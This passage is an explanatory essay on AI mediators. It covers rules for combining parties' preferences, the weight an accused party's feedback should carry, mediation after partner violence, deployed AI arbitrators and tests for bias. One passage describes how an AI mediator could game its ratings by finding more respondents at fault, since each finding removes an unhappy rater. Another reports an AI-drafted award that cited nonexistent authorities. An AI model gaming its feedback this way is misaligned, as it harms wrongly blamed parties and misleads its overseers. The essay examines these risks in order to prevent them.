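In one test, the two simulated groups preferred the MaxMin model's answers to the original model's 57.5% and 60% of the time. The figures for ordinary training were 56% and 52% when the groups were equal in size, and 55% and 45% when one outnumbered the other ten to one. The tests used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little, but the ten-to-one minority did worse in all three datasets.

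The groups in these experiments were also easier to reconcile than a buyer and a seller. In one experiment, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, and the model learned to write short, positive reviews. No settlement in the jersey table gives both the buyer and the seller what they want.

MaxMin-RLHF also protects each group's average rating rather than each person. A coin toss between A and D gives buyers and sellers 5.5 each on average, while C gives them 5. Apart from the penalty for straying from the original model, the method would therefore favour a mediator that switches between these two extremes. The operator can prevent this by training on the lower of the two predicted ratings in each dispute. With β at 2 and an original model that proposes each settlement equally often, the trained model would propose C 51% of the time, B 31%, A 11% and D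 7%. Training on the average of the two ratings gave A 33%.

Later methods mostly adjust the groups' weights. *MPO* (2025) shows that maximin is equivalent to a weighted sum whose weights shift to whichever group is worst off. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) adjusts each group's weight based on how well the model has served that group so far. In tests with a small model and multiple-choice survey questions, this was the fairest of the methods compared. *APPA* (2026) also uses adaptive weights and reports the score of the worst-served group, but that score is again an average over many questions.

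*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) instead adjusts whose ratings are collected. Its method spends a limited budget on asking people whose preferences an AI predicts poorly or whose welfare the designer considers more important, and uses AI predictions for everyone else. On a platform where few sellers reply, this could mean paying for more sellers' ratings before changing any weights.

Wojtowicz and colleagues developed the training equivalent of a veto. Their method maximises total welfare while keeping everyone above a floor, by giving extra weight only to people who would otherwise fall below it. They tested it on 2,387 people's preferences about chatbot answers. The other methods left some of these people worse off than a model that chose at random. A floor prevented this but lowered average welfare, mainly because accommodating a small number of people greatly reduced the welfare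 of others. Like MaxMin-RLHF, the method guarantees an average over many questions, so a mediator would still need a separate floor for each dispute.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-tested AI mediator that uses a formal combination rule is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to find common ground on political questions. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system and reports experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

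About five people receive a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each privately writes a short opinion. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements for the group. A personalised reward model then uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.

The system combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the drafts two at a time. A draft wins if a majority prefers it to each of the others. If the majorities form a circle, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X, the method compares the strength of the victories. It also prevents nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote.

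In the experiments, the system repeated this simulated election to produce several winning drafts, which the participants ranked themselves. Each participant then wrote a private critique of the top statement. The system used the critiques to draft revised statements, and the participants ranked these and chose between the best original and the best revision.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were participants with some training and a bonus for winning, not professionals, and this comparison had no critique stage. Participants also preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. Agreement within groups, measured as the gap between the shares on each side of the question, rose by about 8 percentage points. It did not rise in groups whose members only read each other's opinions.

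Tessler and colleagues also measured how much the statements reflected dissenters' views. They placed each opinion and statement on a line from disagreement to agreement with a text-analysis model, then calculated what mixture of majority and minority opinions best matched each statement. Dissenters made up 29% of the groups on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the original statements. After the critiques, their weight rose to 0.36.

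This may be a good way to protect a minority, who presumably had more to object to in the first draft. In a dispute over money, it could reward whoever complains most. An operator should check whether a party who objects to every draft gets better terms than one who corrects only real mistakes.

An earlier version of the system combined predicted scores, using rules that ranged from taking the average to taking the lowest score. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that rankings avoid comparing the strength of different people's preferences and make it harder to gain by overstating them. But someone can still exaggerate in the written opinion that the system uses to predict their ranking. The predictions may also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. The article suggests showing participants their predicted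 rankings so that they can correct them.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, even on Habermas's own theory. The paper adds that endorsement alone is a poor measure of quality, because participants also need to trace and contest how the system represents them. The machine also doesn't check facts, so a group can endorse a false statement, which is a serious defect in a dispute about what a web page said.

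Later work is mostly designed for larger groups. Tessler and colleagues (2026) propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and combining the tables' statements in stages. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and writing through several rounds takes time.

With only two voters, the Schulze method can't choose between settlements that the buyer and the seller rank in reverse order, because every comparison is tied at one vote each. The system's search through many drafts is more useful to a mediator. Suppose the seller has a Bryant jersey in stock, and the mediator suggests an exchange that the buyer would rate 8 and the seller 6. It would win under the sum, the product and maximin, and under a weighted sum with any buyer's weight between about 0.3 and 0.67.

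## How much an alleged wrongdoer's feedback should count

All of these combination rules treat a party accused of wrongdoing like any other party. Many people would object that a man accused of hitting his wife has a weaker claim to shape a settlement than she does. They are right if the accusation is true, but a mediator usually starts work before anyone has established whether it is.

### Allegation, admission and finding

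An allegation is one party's claim that the other has done wrong. An admission is the respondent's own statement that he did it. A finding is the conclusion of someone with authority to decide, such as a court or an arbitrator, after examining the evidence. The respondent's feedback could reasonably carry these weights at each stage:

| Stage | Account | Comments on a draft | Satisfaction rating |
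|---|---|---|---|
| Allegation | As much credence as the evidence supports | Same weight as the complainant's | Same weight as the complainant's |
| Admission | Strong evidence of what he admits, little evidence about the rest | Full weight on accuracy and on what he can deliver, none on whether he owes a remedy | Full weight on treatment, little on outcome |
| Finding | Little credence on the points decided, unless he has new evidence | As after an admission, plus any error that might justify an appeal | As after an admission |

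If the seller admits that he sent the wrong jersey, his wish to keep the $75 stops counting, because he isn't entitled to it. A comment from him that the return label has the wrong address still counts as much as it would have before the admission.

The strength of a finding depends on the standard of proof used to reach it. For *Justice From the Victim's Perspective*, the psychiatrist Judith Herman (2005) interviewed 22 survivors of sexual and domestic violence. Five had both filed a criminal complaint and sued for damages. All five won their suits or received a settlement, although none of the criminal charges had led to a conviction. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while American civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than false. A failed prosecution therefore does not establish innocence, and a seller's suspension does not prove fraud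 if the marketplace suspends sellers at a 60% probability of fraud. An operator that records a finding should also record who made it, what standard they used, and whether an appeal is pending.

### Equal weight

The argument for weighing both sides equally starts from an old legal rule, *audi alteram partem*, or "hear the other side". The philosopher Stuart Hampshire thought that people who disagree about what justice requires could still accept this rule, because any fair way of settling their disagreement depends on it. Hearing the respondent also makes the mediator's conclusions more accurate. Accusations are also sometimes wrong. In the earlier example, a complaint raised the chance that the seller was at fault to 75%, so a rule that discounted feedback from every accused seller would wrongly discount it from the one in four who were not at fault.

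Such a rule would also encourage accusations. Under the weighted sum, the buyer gets a full refund and keeps the jersey (A) if her weight is above 0.4375, and gets nothing (D) if it is below. The platform might give an accused party a weight of 0.4 and the accuser 0.6. If the buyer accuses the seller of misdescribing the jersey, and the seller accuses her of inventing a complaint to get it free, the discounts cancel.

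| Accusations filed | Buyer's weight | Settlement | Buyer's rating | Seller's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the buyer's | 0.6 | A | 10 | 2 |
| Only the seller's | 0.4 | D | 1 | 9 |
| Both | 0.5 | A | 10 | 2 |

The evidence about the listing is the same in every row. A seller who waits for the complaint gains nothing by accusing the buyer in return, since A still wins at 0.5. He does better to accuse her first and hope she doesn't know to accuse him back. A company that handles hundreds of disputes will learn this quickly, but a customer with only one probably won't. Even a small discount is enough, because if both parties start with equal weight, an accusation only has to lower the buyer's by a little more than 0.06.

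People do use accusations this way. In five of the cases Herman studied, the defendant sued the person who had sued him. Courts dismissed all five suits, but defending against them was expensive and distressing for the survivors. Herman adds that violent partners often seek mutual restraining orders, or petition for custody of the children, to make their victims back down. A rule that gave less weight to feedback from anyone accused would therefore let some wrongdoers weaken their victims' feedback by accusing them.

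Giving both parties' feedback equal weight has two weaknesses. Once the facts are known, it becomes absurd, since a burglar should not have half the say over whether to return a stolen television. Before then, it assumes that equal formal weight gives both parties equal influence, which may not be true.

### Stronger parties and informal rules

Richard Delgado and colleagues disputed that assumption in *Fairness and Formality* (1985). Drawing on social psychology, they argued that prejudiced people are more likely to act on their prejudice in a private room with few rules than in a formal, public setting, where rules and ceremony remind them that everyone is supposed to be equal. They therefore favored keeping disputes between people of very unequal power in court, or adding formal safeguards. The Albuquerque small claims study partly fits their prediction, because the gaps between ethnic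 groups were larger in mediation than in court.

In *The Mediation Alternative* (1991), Trina Grillo criticized the mediation that California required of divorcing parents who disagreed over custody. Mediators often discouraged talk of blame and asked both parents to look to the future. A parent with a serious grievance had to give up much more to follow this instruction. If a mother objected that the discussion ignored how her husband had treated her, she risked appearing bitter or uncooperative. Grillo objected mainly to mediation being mandatory, and thought it could help people who freely chose it.

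Defenders of mediation can answer that court has the same faults. Most of Herman's interviewees believed that money and social status had strongly influenced their cases, and several thought that the legal contest favoured whoever was most willing to bully. There is also little direct evidence that informality itself causes bias. In an article discussed by Shack (2018) in *The Role of Prejudice and Bias in ADR*, Gilat Bachar and Deborah Hensler consider whether informal processes encourage prejudice and answer in its title, "We Still Don't Know".

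Delgado's explanation applies poorly to a language model, which has no audience to embarrass it, but Grillo's applies rather well. A mediator instructed to be constructive and forward-looking may treat every mention of past harm as an obstacle. The operator's instructions should at least let each party state, once and in full, what they think the other did. The operator can also easily add some formality by having the model ask both sides the same questions, give written reasons and keep a complete record for appeal.

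### Priority for the person harmed

Herman's interviews provide the best argument for giving the complainant more weight. In her view, victims' needs often conflict with a court's demands. Victims need to tell their story in their own way and have some control over events, but the court makes them answer yes-or-no questions and follow rules they may not understand. Many also fear retaliation. The respondent has much to lose too, but if the allegation is true, a badly run process can repeat the original harm to the victim.

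She also points out that constitutional protections for the accused exist to restrain the state, not to protect private citizens from one another. A mediator can't imprison anyone, so perhaps a respondent in mediation needs fewer protections than a defendant. This argument is reasonable if a settlement costs the seller $75, but much weaker if a father loses his time with his children or an employee loses his job.

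A bigger difficulty is that, when an allegation is first made, the mediator doesn't yet know who has been harmed. It can still prioritize protection by keeping the parties apart, letting an anxious complainant choose the time and the channel, and allowing breaks. These steps place little burden on a respondent who turns out to be blameless. If both parties say they are afraid, the mediator can protect both, so nobody gains by asking first. A measure that places a heavy burden on the other person, such as having to leave the family home, needs evidence and normally a court.

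The survivors' priorities are another reason not to discount the respondent's account. Above all, they wanted their families, communities or the authorities to acknowledge and condemn the crime, and most gave punishment for its own sake a low priority. One woman had accused her father of incest, which he denied. She wanted a confession or corroboration that her family would believe, so that "the full weight of the accusation" would not rest on her alone. If a mediator had dismissed the father's account because she had accused him, the family could easily have rejected its conclusion, so a finding made after hearing him would have been worth much more to her.

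Herman's interviewees were about evenly divided on apologies, whereas most of the crime victims in Canberra wanted one. Some of her interviewees hoped for an apology above everything else, while others thought it would be another manipulation. One woman wanted to keep her brother, who had abused her, at a distance, and she expected an apology to bring pressure to forgive him and have a closer relationship. Only five of the 22 interviewees had received an apology they considered genuine. A mediator should therefore ask a complainant whether she wants an apology before it invites or delivers one.

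Herman found her interviewees through lawyers, victim advocates and personal contacts, and most had college degrees, so their views may not be typical. Because she set out to study victims, her interviews can show what justice means to people who have suffered these crimes, but not how often accusations are mistaken or what a wrongly accused person needs.

### Discounting hostile preferences

Perhaps the mediator should give different weights to preferences rather than to people. Harsanyi, the economist behind the theorem about weighted sums, argued for this in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*. As a utilitarian, he judged policies by how well they satisfied everyone's preferences, but he excluded preferences that came from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He reasoned that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards one person can't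 oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite. Harsanyi still counted the spiteful person as a member of the moral community, but wrote that the hostile part of his personality "has no claim for a hearing".

Harsanyi acknowledged that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart disagreed. Smart thought that even a sadist's pleasure is good in itself, and that sadism is bad because of the suffering it causes. The two views lead to the same decision in most disputes, since the harm usually outweighs the pleasure. They can differ when many people enjoy one person's humiliation, because Smart has to count all their enjoyment and Harsanyi can ignore it.

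A single low rating can combine complaints that Harsanyi's rule treats differently. A seller who has admitted deceiving a buyer might give the mediator 1 out of 5 both because he resents having to pay and because the mediator never opened his screenshots. Under the rule, the operator should disregard the resentment but give full weight to the complaint about the screenshots. The operator can ask about the two separately and check the transcript to see whether the mediator opened the screenshots.

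The same rule applies to complainants, and there it seems too strict. Harsanyi's list includes resentment, which many victims feel with good reason. Herman cites the legal philosopher Jeffrie Murphy, who considered a victim's resentment valid and deserving of recognition, and the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought that shared indignation binds a community together. Harsanyi's own reasoning suggests drawing the line at a wish for the wrongdoer to suffer. A buyer who wants the seller to admit the deception isn't asking for that, even if she is furious. If she wants the mediator to humiliate him in front of his other customers, goodwill towards her gives nobody a reason to help.

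An innocent seller who has to refund $75 will justifiably resent it. Nobody can distinguish him from a guilty seller who resents being caught by looking at his rating alone. The operator should therefore discount resentment at the outcome only after an admission or a reliable finding of wrongdoing.

Even then, it should not let an AI's own findings determine whose ratings count. Imagine that an AI decides 100 disputes, that winners rate it 4.5 out of 5 on average and losers 3.0, and that both parties always respond. Its mean rating is 3.75 whoever wins. Now the operator discards the ratings of every respondent whom the AI has found at fault:

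| Respondents found at fault | Ratings that remain | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 4.0 |
| 90 | 110 | 4.36 |

If the AI's own findings of fault decide whose ratings are removed, it can raise its score by blaming more people, because each finding removes an unhappy rater. Training on these ratings would push it to find fault more often. The operator can avoid this by keeping every respondent's ratings of how the AI treated them, and by using only independent findings to decide which complaints about outcomes to discount.

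Harsanyi also discounted some preferences for a reason that involves no judgement of anyone's character. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he gives the example of a man with pneumonia who asks for medicine B because he doesn't know that only A would cure him. Harsanyi would go by what the man would want if he knew the facts. He thought well-informed people would presumably give less weight to satisfaction that rests on a mistake. This applies to a buyer who is delighted with a $10 voucher because nobody told her she was owed $75, and to a seller who is angry because he wrongly believes the mediator ignored his screenshot. The mediator should supply the missing fact and ask again, because guessing what someone would want if better informed gives the operator an easy excuse to replace any rating it dislikes.

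### Preventing domination

The criminologist John Braithwaite, a leading theorist of restorative justice, would have the mediator pay attention to power. He and the philosopher Philip Pettit developed a political theory that defines freedom as not living at someone else's mercy. On this view, a wife whose husband could hurt her whenever he liked is unfree even when he does not. In 2002, Braithwaite proposed standards for restorative meetings that call on participants to counter any attempt to silence or dominate someone, and on the facilitator to do so if the participants are too afraid to.

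The mediator can apply this view without knowing who is guilty. It can ask each party privately what the other could do to them if they refused a proposal. A husband might cut off the household's money, and a manager might dismiss the employee who complained about him. Sometimes the accused is the weaker party. If a manager accuses a junior employee of theft, the employee needs protection from domination even though he is the alleged wrongdoer. A rule that gives priority to complainants would wrongly favor the manager.

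But the answers can be hard to interpret, since both parties may honestly feel threatened. The seller holds the buyer's money, and the buyer can damage the seller's business with a hostile review. Preventing domination also doesn't produce a numerical weight for anyone's rating. It is better at ruling things out, for example by letting either party reject any settlement without the other learning who rejected it. But a veto alone can favour the stronger party, who may be content with no agreement. The weaker party also needs a way to take the dispute to someone who can decide it, as eBay's buyers had.

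Braithwaite's version of restorative justice could itself become oppressive. Herman quotes him calling for "vigorous moralizing about guilt", in which the community confronts the wrongdoer with its resentment and then invites him to come to terms with it. This may be fair to someone who has accepted responsibility, as restorative justice normally requires. But if he denies the accusation, having a roomful of people condemn him is also a form of domination.

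### Mediation after partner violence

Violence between partners is a severe test for all four views, and over half of the separating parents whom family courts refer to mediation report it, according to *Intimate Partner Violence and Custody Decisions*, the public record of a trial in Washington, DC. *Mediating when domestic violence is a factor*, an older survey of court programmes, estimated that at least half of their cases involved violence, but that the programmes excluded only about 5% of all cases over safety or unequal power. If both of the survey's figures are right, the programmes mediated at least nine in ten of the cases that involved violence.

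Krieger (2002), in *The Dangers of Mediation in Domestic Violence Cases*, objected that compulsory mediation turns domestic violence back into a private matter and makes abusers less accountable. According to StopVAW, a website about violence against women, a victim may not look frightened during mediation, even while she is working out what might happen if she defied her partner. A model that reads only her messages could easily mistake her calm replies for free consent. Others think bans on such mediation go too far. Graham (2010), in *Mediation in Divorce Proceedings Involving Domestic Violence*, reports an argument by Mary Adkins, then a student director of Yale's domestic violence clinic, that many states should reconsider their restrictions.

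Any policy depends on knowing which couples have a history of violence. Ballard, Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues (2011) write in *Detecting Intimate Partner Violence in Family and Divorce Mediation* that mediators have to detect violence before they can decide whether and how to mediate. In *Detection of Intimate Partner Violence and Recommendation for Joint Family Mediation*, Rossi, Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned cases to two screening methods. Detailed questions about particular violent acts uncovered more victims than a shorter set of broad questions, according to Palo Alto University's *Behaviorally Specific Detailed Assessment Tools Uncover More Intimate Partner Violence Victimization*. This makes sense, because someone who would not call her marriage violent may still remember that her husband once choked her.

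An AI mediator could ask such questions patiently and word them the same way every time. But a controlling partner may read her phone, and she could be in danger if he finds what she disclosed. The mediator would also need a person to interpret the answers. The Washington court's screeners relied on their own judgement and paid particular attention to weapons, injuries, fear of the other parent and whether the violence was getting worse.

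The DC Superior Court used to send cases with serious violence back to a judge. *New Services for Families in the DC Superior Court* (Adams, Applegate and colleagues, 2019) describes a randomised trial in which the court compared this practice with two forms of mediation. The trial covered cases where both parents were willing to mediate but the screeners thought it inappropriate for them to meet. Sixty-seven cases went back to court. Another 64 went to shuttle mediation, in which the parents never saw or spoke to each other and the mediator walked between their rooms. In the remaining 65, the parents and the mediator used a video link from three separate rooms.

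In the immediate results reported in *Intimate Partner Violence (IPV) and Family Dispute Resolution*, parents felt safer in shuttle or video mediation than in court and were more satisfied with the process. Shack (2021), in *For Family Cases Involving Reports of Intimate Partner Violence, Shuttle and Videoconference*, reports that 87% of parents who mediated thought the process suited their case, compared with 76% of those who went to court. Parents who mediated were no more satisfied with the outcome, and custody arrangements did not differ significantly. Shuttle mediation produced an agreement in 43% of cases and video mediation in 22%.

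Holtzworth-Munroe, Applegate and colleagues (2021) found in *Intimate Partner Violence and Family Dispute Resolution* that the difference in satisfaction had disappeared a year later. They also found no significant differences in continuing violence or in how often the parents returned to court. Parents who had gone to court reported more social support, and those who had used video mediation reported more symptoms of trauma than those in shuttle mediation. The researchers concluded that the follow-up did not clearly favour mediation or court.

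The trial is too small to show that mediation is as safe as court. If violence had continued in 30% of the families who went to court and 40% of those who mediated, a trial of this size would probably have missed the difference. Still, the results count against the claim that mediation after violence is always worse than court. They also support Grillo's distinction between choosing mediation and having to attend it, since nobody in the trial had to mediate.

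An AI can do shuttle mediation by carrying messages between people who never meet, but it may not give them the protection that the parents in Washington had. Those parents were in separate rooms of a court building with trained staff nearby, whereas a woman using an AI mediator at home may have her husband standing behind her as she types.

### When to refuse or stop

The Washington trial excluded cases that involved an immediate danger, an open child abuse investigation, a pending criminal case that would interfere, or a parent who was not competent to take part. According to *Efficacy of family mediation and the role of family violence*, Australia makes most separating parents attempt mediation before going to court, but practitioners have to screen for violence and coercion and refer unsuitable cases to a court. An AI mediator should have at least these limits. It should also refuse to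 mediate when someone can't safely say no, because consent is what justifies a mediated settlement.

If the mediator tells a husband that it is ending mediation because his wife has described violence, this may provoke more violence. It should let either party leave privately, tell the other only that mediation has ended, and pass the case to a trained person. Someone could falsely claim to be afraid in order to get out, but that would only move the case to court, with no finding against the other party. The cases sent to court in Washington took three times as long to resolve, but that delay is much less harmful than forcing a frightened person to negotiate.

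### People who give no feedback

A settlement can satisfy both parties but harm somebody who never rated it. If two parents each rate one custody plan 8 and another 7, every combination rule in the previous section chooses the first, even if it would make their child miserable. The Washington trial also relied on parents to report how their children were doing. Mediated agreements and other final documents in the mediation groups more often limited arguments in front of the children (44% against 14% in the court group) and the use of children to carry messages (35% against 10%). Yet a year later, the parents' reports showed no significant difference in how the children were doing.

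A model could predict the child's rating, but nobody could easily check the prediction, and each parent would try to influence it. It would be safer to set conditions the parents can't bargain away and have a court or an independent representative for the child review the plan. Even a list of children's rights leaves difficult choices. Australian law includes a child's right to know and be cared for by both parents, which may conflict with the child's safety if one parent is violent.

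Other victims can also be missing. Ross Cheit, who was abused as a child by a camp director, sued the choir that ran the camp. He told Herman that he had wanted the choir to write to everyone who had been at the camp, but that its lawyers replied that this was not a remedy for his claim. Another man said the Catholic Church kept assigning the priest who had abused him to places with children, while people who sued signed confidentiality agreements. In cases like these, both parties may accept a settlement that leaves other people in danger. An AI mediator should not draft a promise of silence about a continuing danger, even if both parties rate it highly.

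## AI mediators in use and how to test them for one-sidedness

In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association opened its AI arbitrator to users for two-party construction disputes in which the parties submit only documents. *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) says the model was trained on the association's past construction awards and on examples labelled by experts, and mentions no training on the parties' ratings. Training of this kind doesn't reward a model for pleasing the people who rate it, but the model can inherit any bias in the old awards.

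The parties check the summaries of their own submissions and send a human arbitrator comments on a summary of the whole case, with a timeline and the key issues. LawNext's *AAA Readies November Launch of AI-Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025) reports that the American Arbitration Association appoints arbitrators by rotation, so a party gains little from knowing how each one tends to rule. The arbitrator also responds to the model's analysis of the issues before the model drafts the award.

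Both parties have to agree to use the service, and at first hardly anyone did. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article from a law firm, says that the service had issued no awards as of March 2026, partly because of the need for consent. The American Arbitration Association's page about the service doesn't give the number of awards, but it advertises "early results" of 20% to 25% faster resolution and savings of at least 35%. Quinn Emanuel reported almost the same figures when there were no awards, so they presumably came from tests or estimates. Until the association publishes awards or win rates, outsiders can't tell whether the drafts favour either side.

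A companion product, the Resolution Simulator, needs only one party's consent. That party submits its side of a case, and the simulator predicts how an arbitrator might decide. The association hopes this will help people get used to the tool, but a prediction based on one side's submission could also make them too optimistic. Because the simulator runs on the AI arbitrator, a company with many disputes could test several versions of its argument and file the one that received the most favorable prediction.

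### An annulled award in Quebec

Keeping a human in charge protects the parties only if the human does the work. In August 2025, a Quebec arbitrator dismissed a claim for about $1.2 million by a centre that houses adults for the public health service. The contract allowed 90 days to give notice of a dispute, but the centre gave notice almost three years after the health service refused to pay. To support his legal reasoning, the arbitrator cited an article, three court judgments and an earlier arbitration award, none of which exist.

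In April 2026, a Quebec Superior Court judge annulled an arbitration award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* after concluding that the arbitrator had probably delegated his authority to AI and failed to review the result. The judge told the parties to choose a new arbitrator. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes the case as apparently the first in which a state court set aside an award drafted by AI.

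The judge's concern was that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's own decision. He quoted an older judgment, which held that people are truly heard only if the person who hears them decides their case. By that standard, parties gain little from speaking to an arbitrator who then signs a machine's draft. The judge did not find that the claimants should have won. He rejected their argument that the 90-day limit was unlawful and noted that an appeal court had upheld a similar clause, so they may well lose again.

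The ruling doesn't ban AI. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) says the distinction is between assisting the decision and driving it, and the judge accepted that a minor use of AI might not justify annulment. But invented citations are unusually easy to check, and in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, Simson (2026) asks how anyone would detect too much reliance on AI when there are none.

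A service that keeps its drafts could partly answer this by comparing them with the final awards. If arbitrators issue 98 of 100 drafts unchanged, the drafts may be excellent or the arbitrators may not be reading them. To find out which, the service could give arbitrators practice cases with deliberate mistakes in the drafts and count how many they correct. It should also record which side the uncorrected mistakes favour.

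Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, a commentary on the ruling, argues that parties are free to let an AI decide all or part of their dispute, and that a court would then have very little room to annul the award. Quebec's courts can't reconsider the merits of any award. A party that consents to a biased AI may therefore have no remedy, which is a strong reason to test for bias beforehand and publish the results.

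### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it helps a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The Act also classifies AI as high-risk if it is used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution (arbitration, mediation and other processes outside court). A recital in the Act's introduction explains that the rule covers alternative dispute resolution when the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

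An AI that drafts binding awards seems clearly covered. Mediation is harder to classify. A model that only carries messages between the buyer and the seller doesn't apply the law. One that proposes a refund because the listing was misleading comes close to applying it, and a signed settlement is usually a binding contract.

The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible, among other duties. These duties were to apply to dispute resolution from August 2, 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027. The Act doesn't specify how to test whether a mediator favours one party, so operators will need their own method even after the duties apply.

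### An experiment with one human side

Hale and Gratch directly tested an AI mediator in live disputes. They recruited 164 people to play the seller in the role-play behind the jersey dispute, and had GPT-4o play every buyer. Each seller divided 100 points among four issues: the refund, the buyer's review, the seller's own review and the apologies. Some disputes had no mediator, some had an online worker with brief instructions, and some had an AI. In the AI condition, a small model read each message and rated the need to step in from 1 to 10. If the rating was above 7, a larger model, GPT-5, wrote to the parties.

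| | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended without agreement | 47% | 58% | 54% |
| Seller's negative emotion after an intervention | fell from 0.24 to 0.18 | no significant change | no significant change |
| Share of opportunities used to suggest a trade-off | 38% | 7% | – |

The differences in how many disputes ended without agreement could easily be due to chance. The emotional effect is better supported. Mediators tend to step in when people are upset, and people often calm down anyway, so Hale and Gratch had the small model mark where it would have stepped in during the unmediated disputes. Negative emotion did not fall significantly after those points.

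The measure is weaker. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the sellers' messages for anger, fear and sadness, and the researchers added the three scores together. Its anger scores agreed moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.58), but its sadness and fear scores hardly agreed with them (0.10 and 0.03). For anger alone, the difference between the conditions was not quite statistically significant.

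Hale and Gratch also tested whether the mediators helped the parties find trades that suited both. The simulated buyer always put 57 of its 100 points on the refund. If a seller put 60 points on getting the buyer's bad review removed, trading a full refund for its removal would give the buyer at least 57 points and the seller at least 60. When the parties' priorities differed in this way, the AI raised sellers' scores more than the human mediators did. The advantage was not statistically significant for buyers, and it narrowly missed significance for the two sides combined (p = 0.056).

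The experiment doesn't show that the AI favoured sellers. The estimated effects for the two sides were similar (0.39 and 0.27 standard deviations), and the experiment wasn't designed to compare them. Because the buyer was simulated, it also can't show whether real buyers would have felt ignored or pressed into a bad deal. The mediator and the buyer were both OpenAI models, so communication between them may have been easier than between two strangers. An experiment with human buyers and a simulated seller would help, and one with people on both sides would be better still.

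The mediator could see how many points each party had given each issue. A real mediator has to ask them, and a seller who knows that his answer will affect the proposal may not answer honestly. The human mediators were also novices, so the results don't show how the AI would compare with a professional.

### Simulated parties on both sides

Simulating every participant makes it possible to run far more mediations. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentMediation, a system built from 330 real civil disputes published by China's Supreme People's Court. Language models played the mediator and the parties in more than 14,000 mediations. At the end of each one, every simulated party accepted the solution, rejected it or expressed uncertainty, and rated its satisfaction on a five-point scale. A model also read the whole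 mediation and estimated the risk of a lawsuit.

The researchers gave some parties a bargaining style. An accommodating party puts the other side's interests first, a competing one puts its own first, and a collaborating one looks for a solution that suits both. Satisfaction and lawsuit risk run from 0 to 100:

| Style of all parties | Mediations in which everyone accepted | Average satisfaction | Lawsuit risk |
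|---|---|---|---|
| None assigned | 82% | 54.8 | 24.0 |
| Collaborating | 99% | 61.1 | 19.0 |
| Accommodating | 97% | 53.4 | 16.8 |
| Competing | 11% | 35.0 | 64.0 |

Accommodating parties almost always accepted, but they were less satisfied than collaborating ones. Chen and colleagues call this surface-level consensus. Although the parties were simulated, the result is a useful warning that a high settlement rate can hide disappointment.

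The main problem for detecting one-sidedness is that the researchers combined all the parties' ratings into one score. When they made only one randomly chosen party accommodating, average satisfaction was 54.2. In a dispute between two people, both might have scored about 54, or the accommodating one 34 and the other 74. In the second case, the mediator would be favoring the less accommodating party, but the average would be the same. Reporting each party's score separately would fix this with almost no extra work.

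Even separate scores would need checking against people. In 50 mediations, a model's satisfaction scores agreed only weakly with the majority opinion of three legal experts (0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The experts agreed with each other no better (0.34), and none of them was a party to the disputes. Simulated ratings can show whether a change to the mediator alters how a model plays a buyer or a seller, but not how a real seller would feel about losing $75.

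The simulated mediations were nevertheless realistic in many respects. Legal experts compared 20 of them with versions that experts had written for the same disputes, and usually found the two equally good on most of 18 criteria. On the mediator's awareness of fairness, they preferred the human version in five cases and the simulated one in two, with 13 ties. The simulated mediator was weaker on the law, citing only 30% of the legal provisions that human experts had listed for the disputes, or 36% with a search tool. A mediator that misses a provision may give one party too little even if it isn't generally biased against that side.

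### Five tests

No single measurement can establish that a mediator is even-handed, because each one misses some kinds of bias. An operator could combine these five:

| Test | Bias it can detect | Bias it can miss | Tried on AI mediators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the parties' positions, names and order | Favouring a role, a name or whoever speaks first | Favouring eloquent or stubborn people | Not by Hale and Gratch or Chen and colleagues; other researchers have swapped the order for AI judges |
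| Compare ratings by side within each outcome | Treating one side with less respect | Giving one side the wrong outcomes | No, because one study had a single human side and the other pooled the ratings |
| Report response rates by side | Hearing mostly from one side | Hearing from unusual members of both sides | Neither study relied on voluntary surveys |
| Have outsiders judge cases without knowing the sides | Unfair terms that the parties accept | Prejudices that the outsiders share | Partly, since experts judged the quality of simulated mediations |
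| Check later whether people kept their agreements | Settlements that one side never really accepted | Unfair terms that a weaker party obeys | Not in either study |

The swap test should come first, because an operator can run it before any real person uses the mediator. The operator can simply exchange the buyer's and seller's names and keep the facts the same. The names should differ in ways that might matter, such as gender, ethnic group, or whether the party is a person or a company. The operator can just as easily reverse the order of the accounts.

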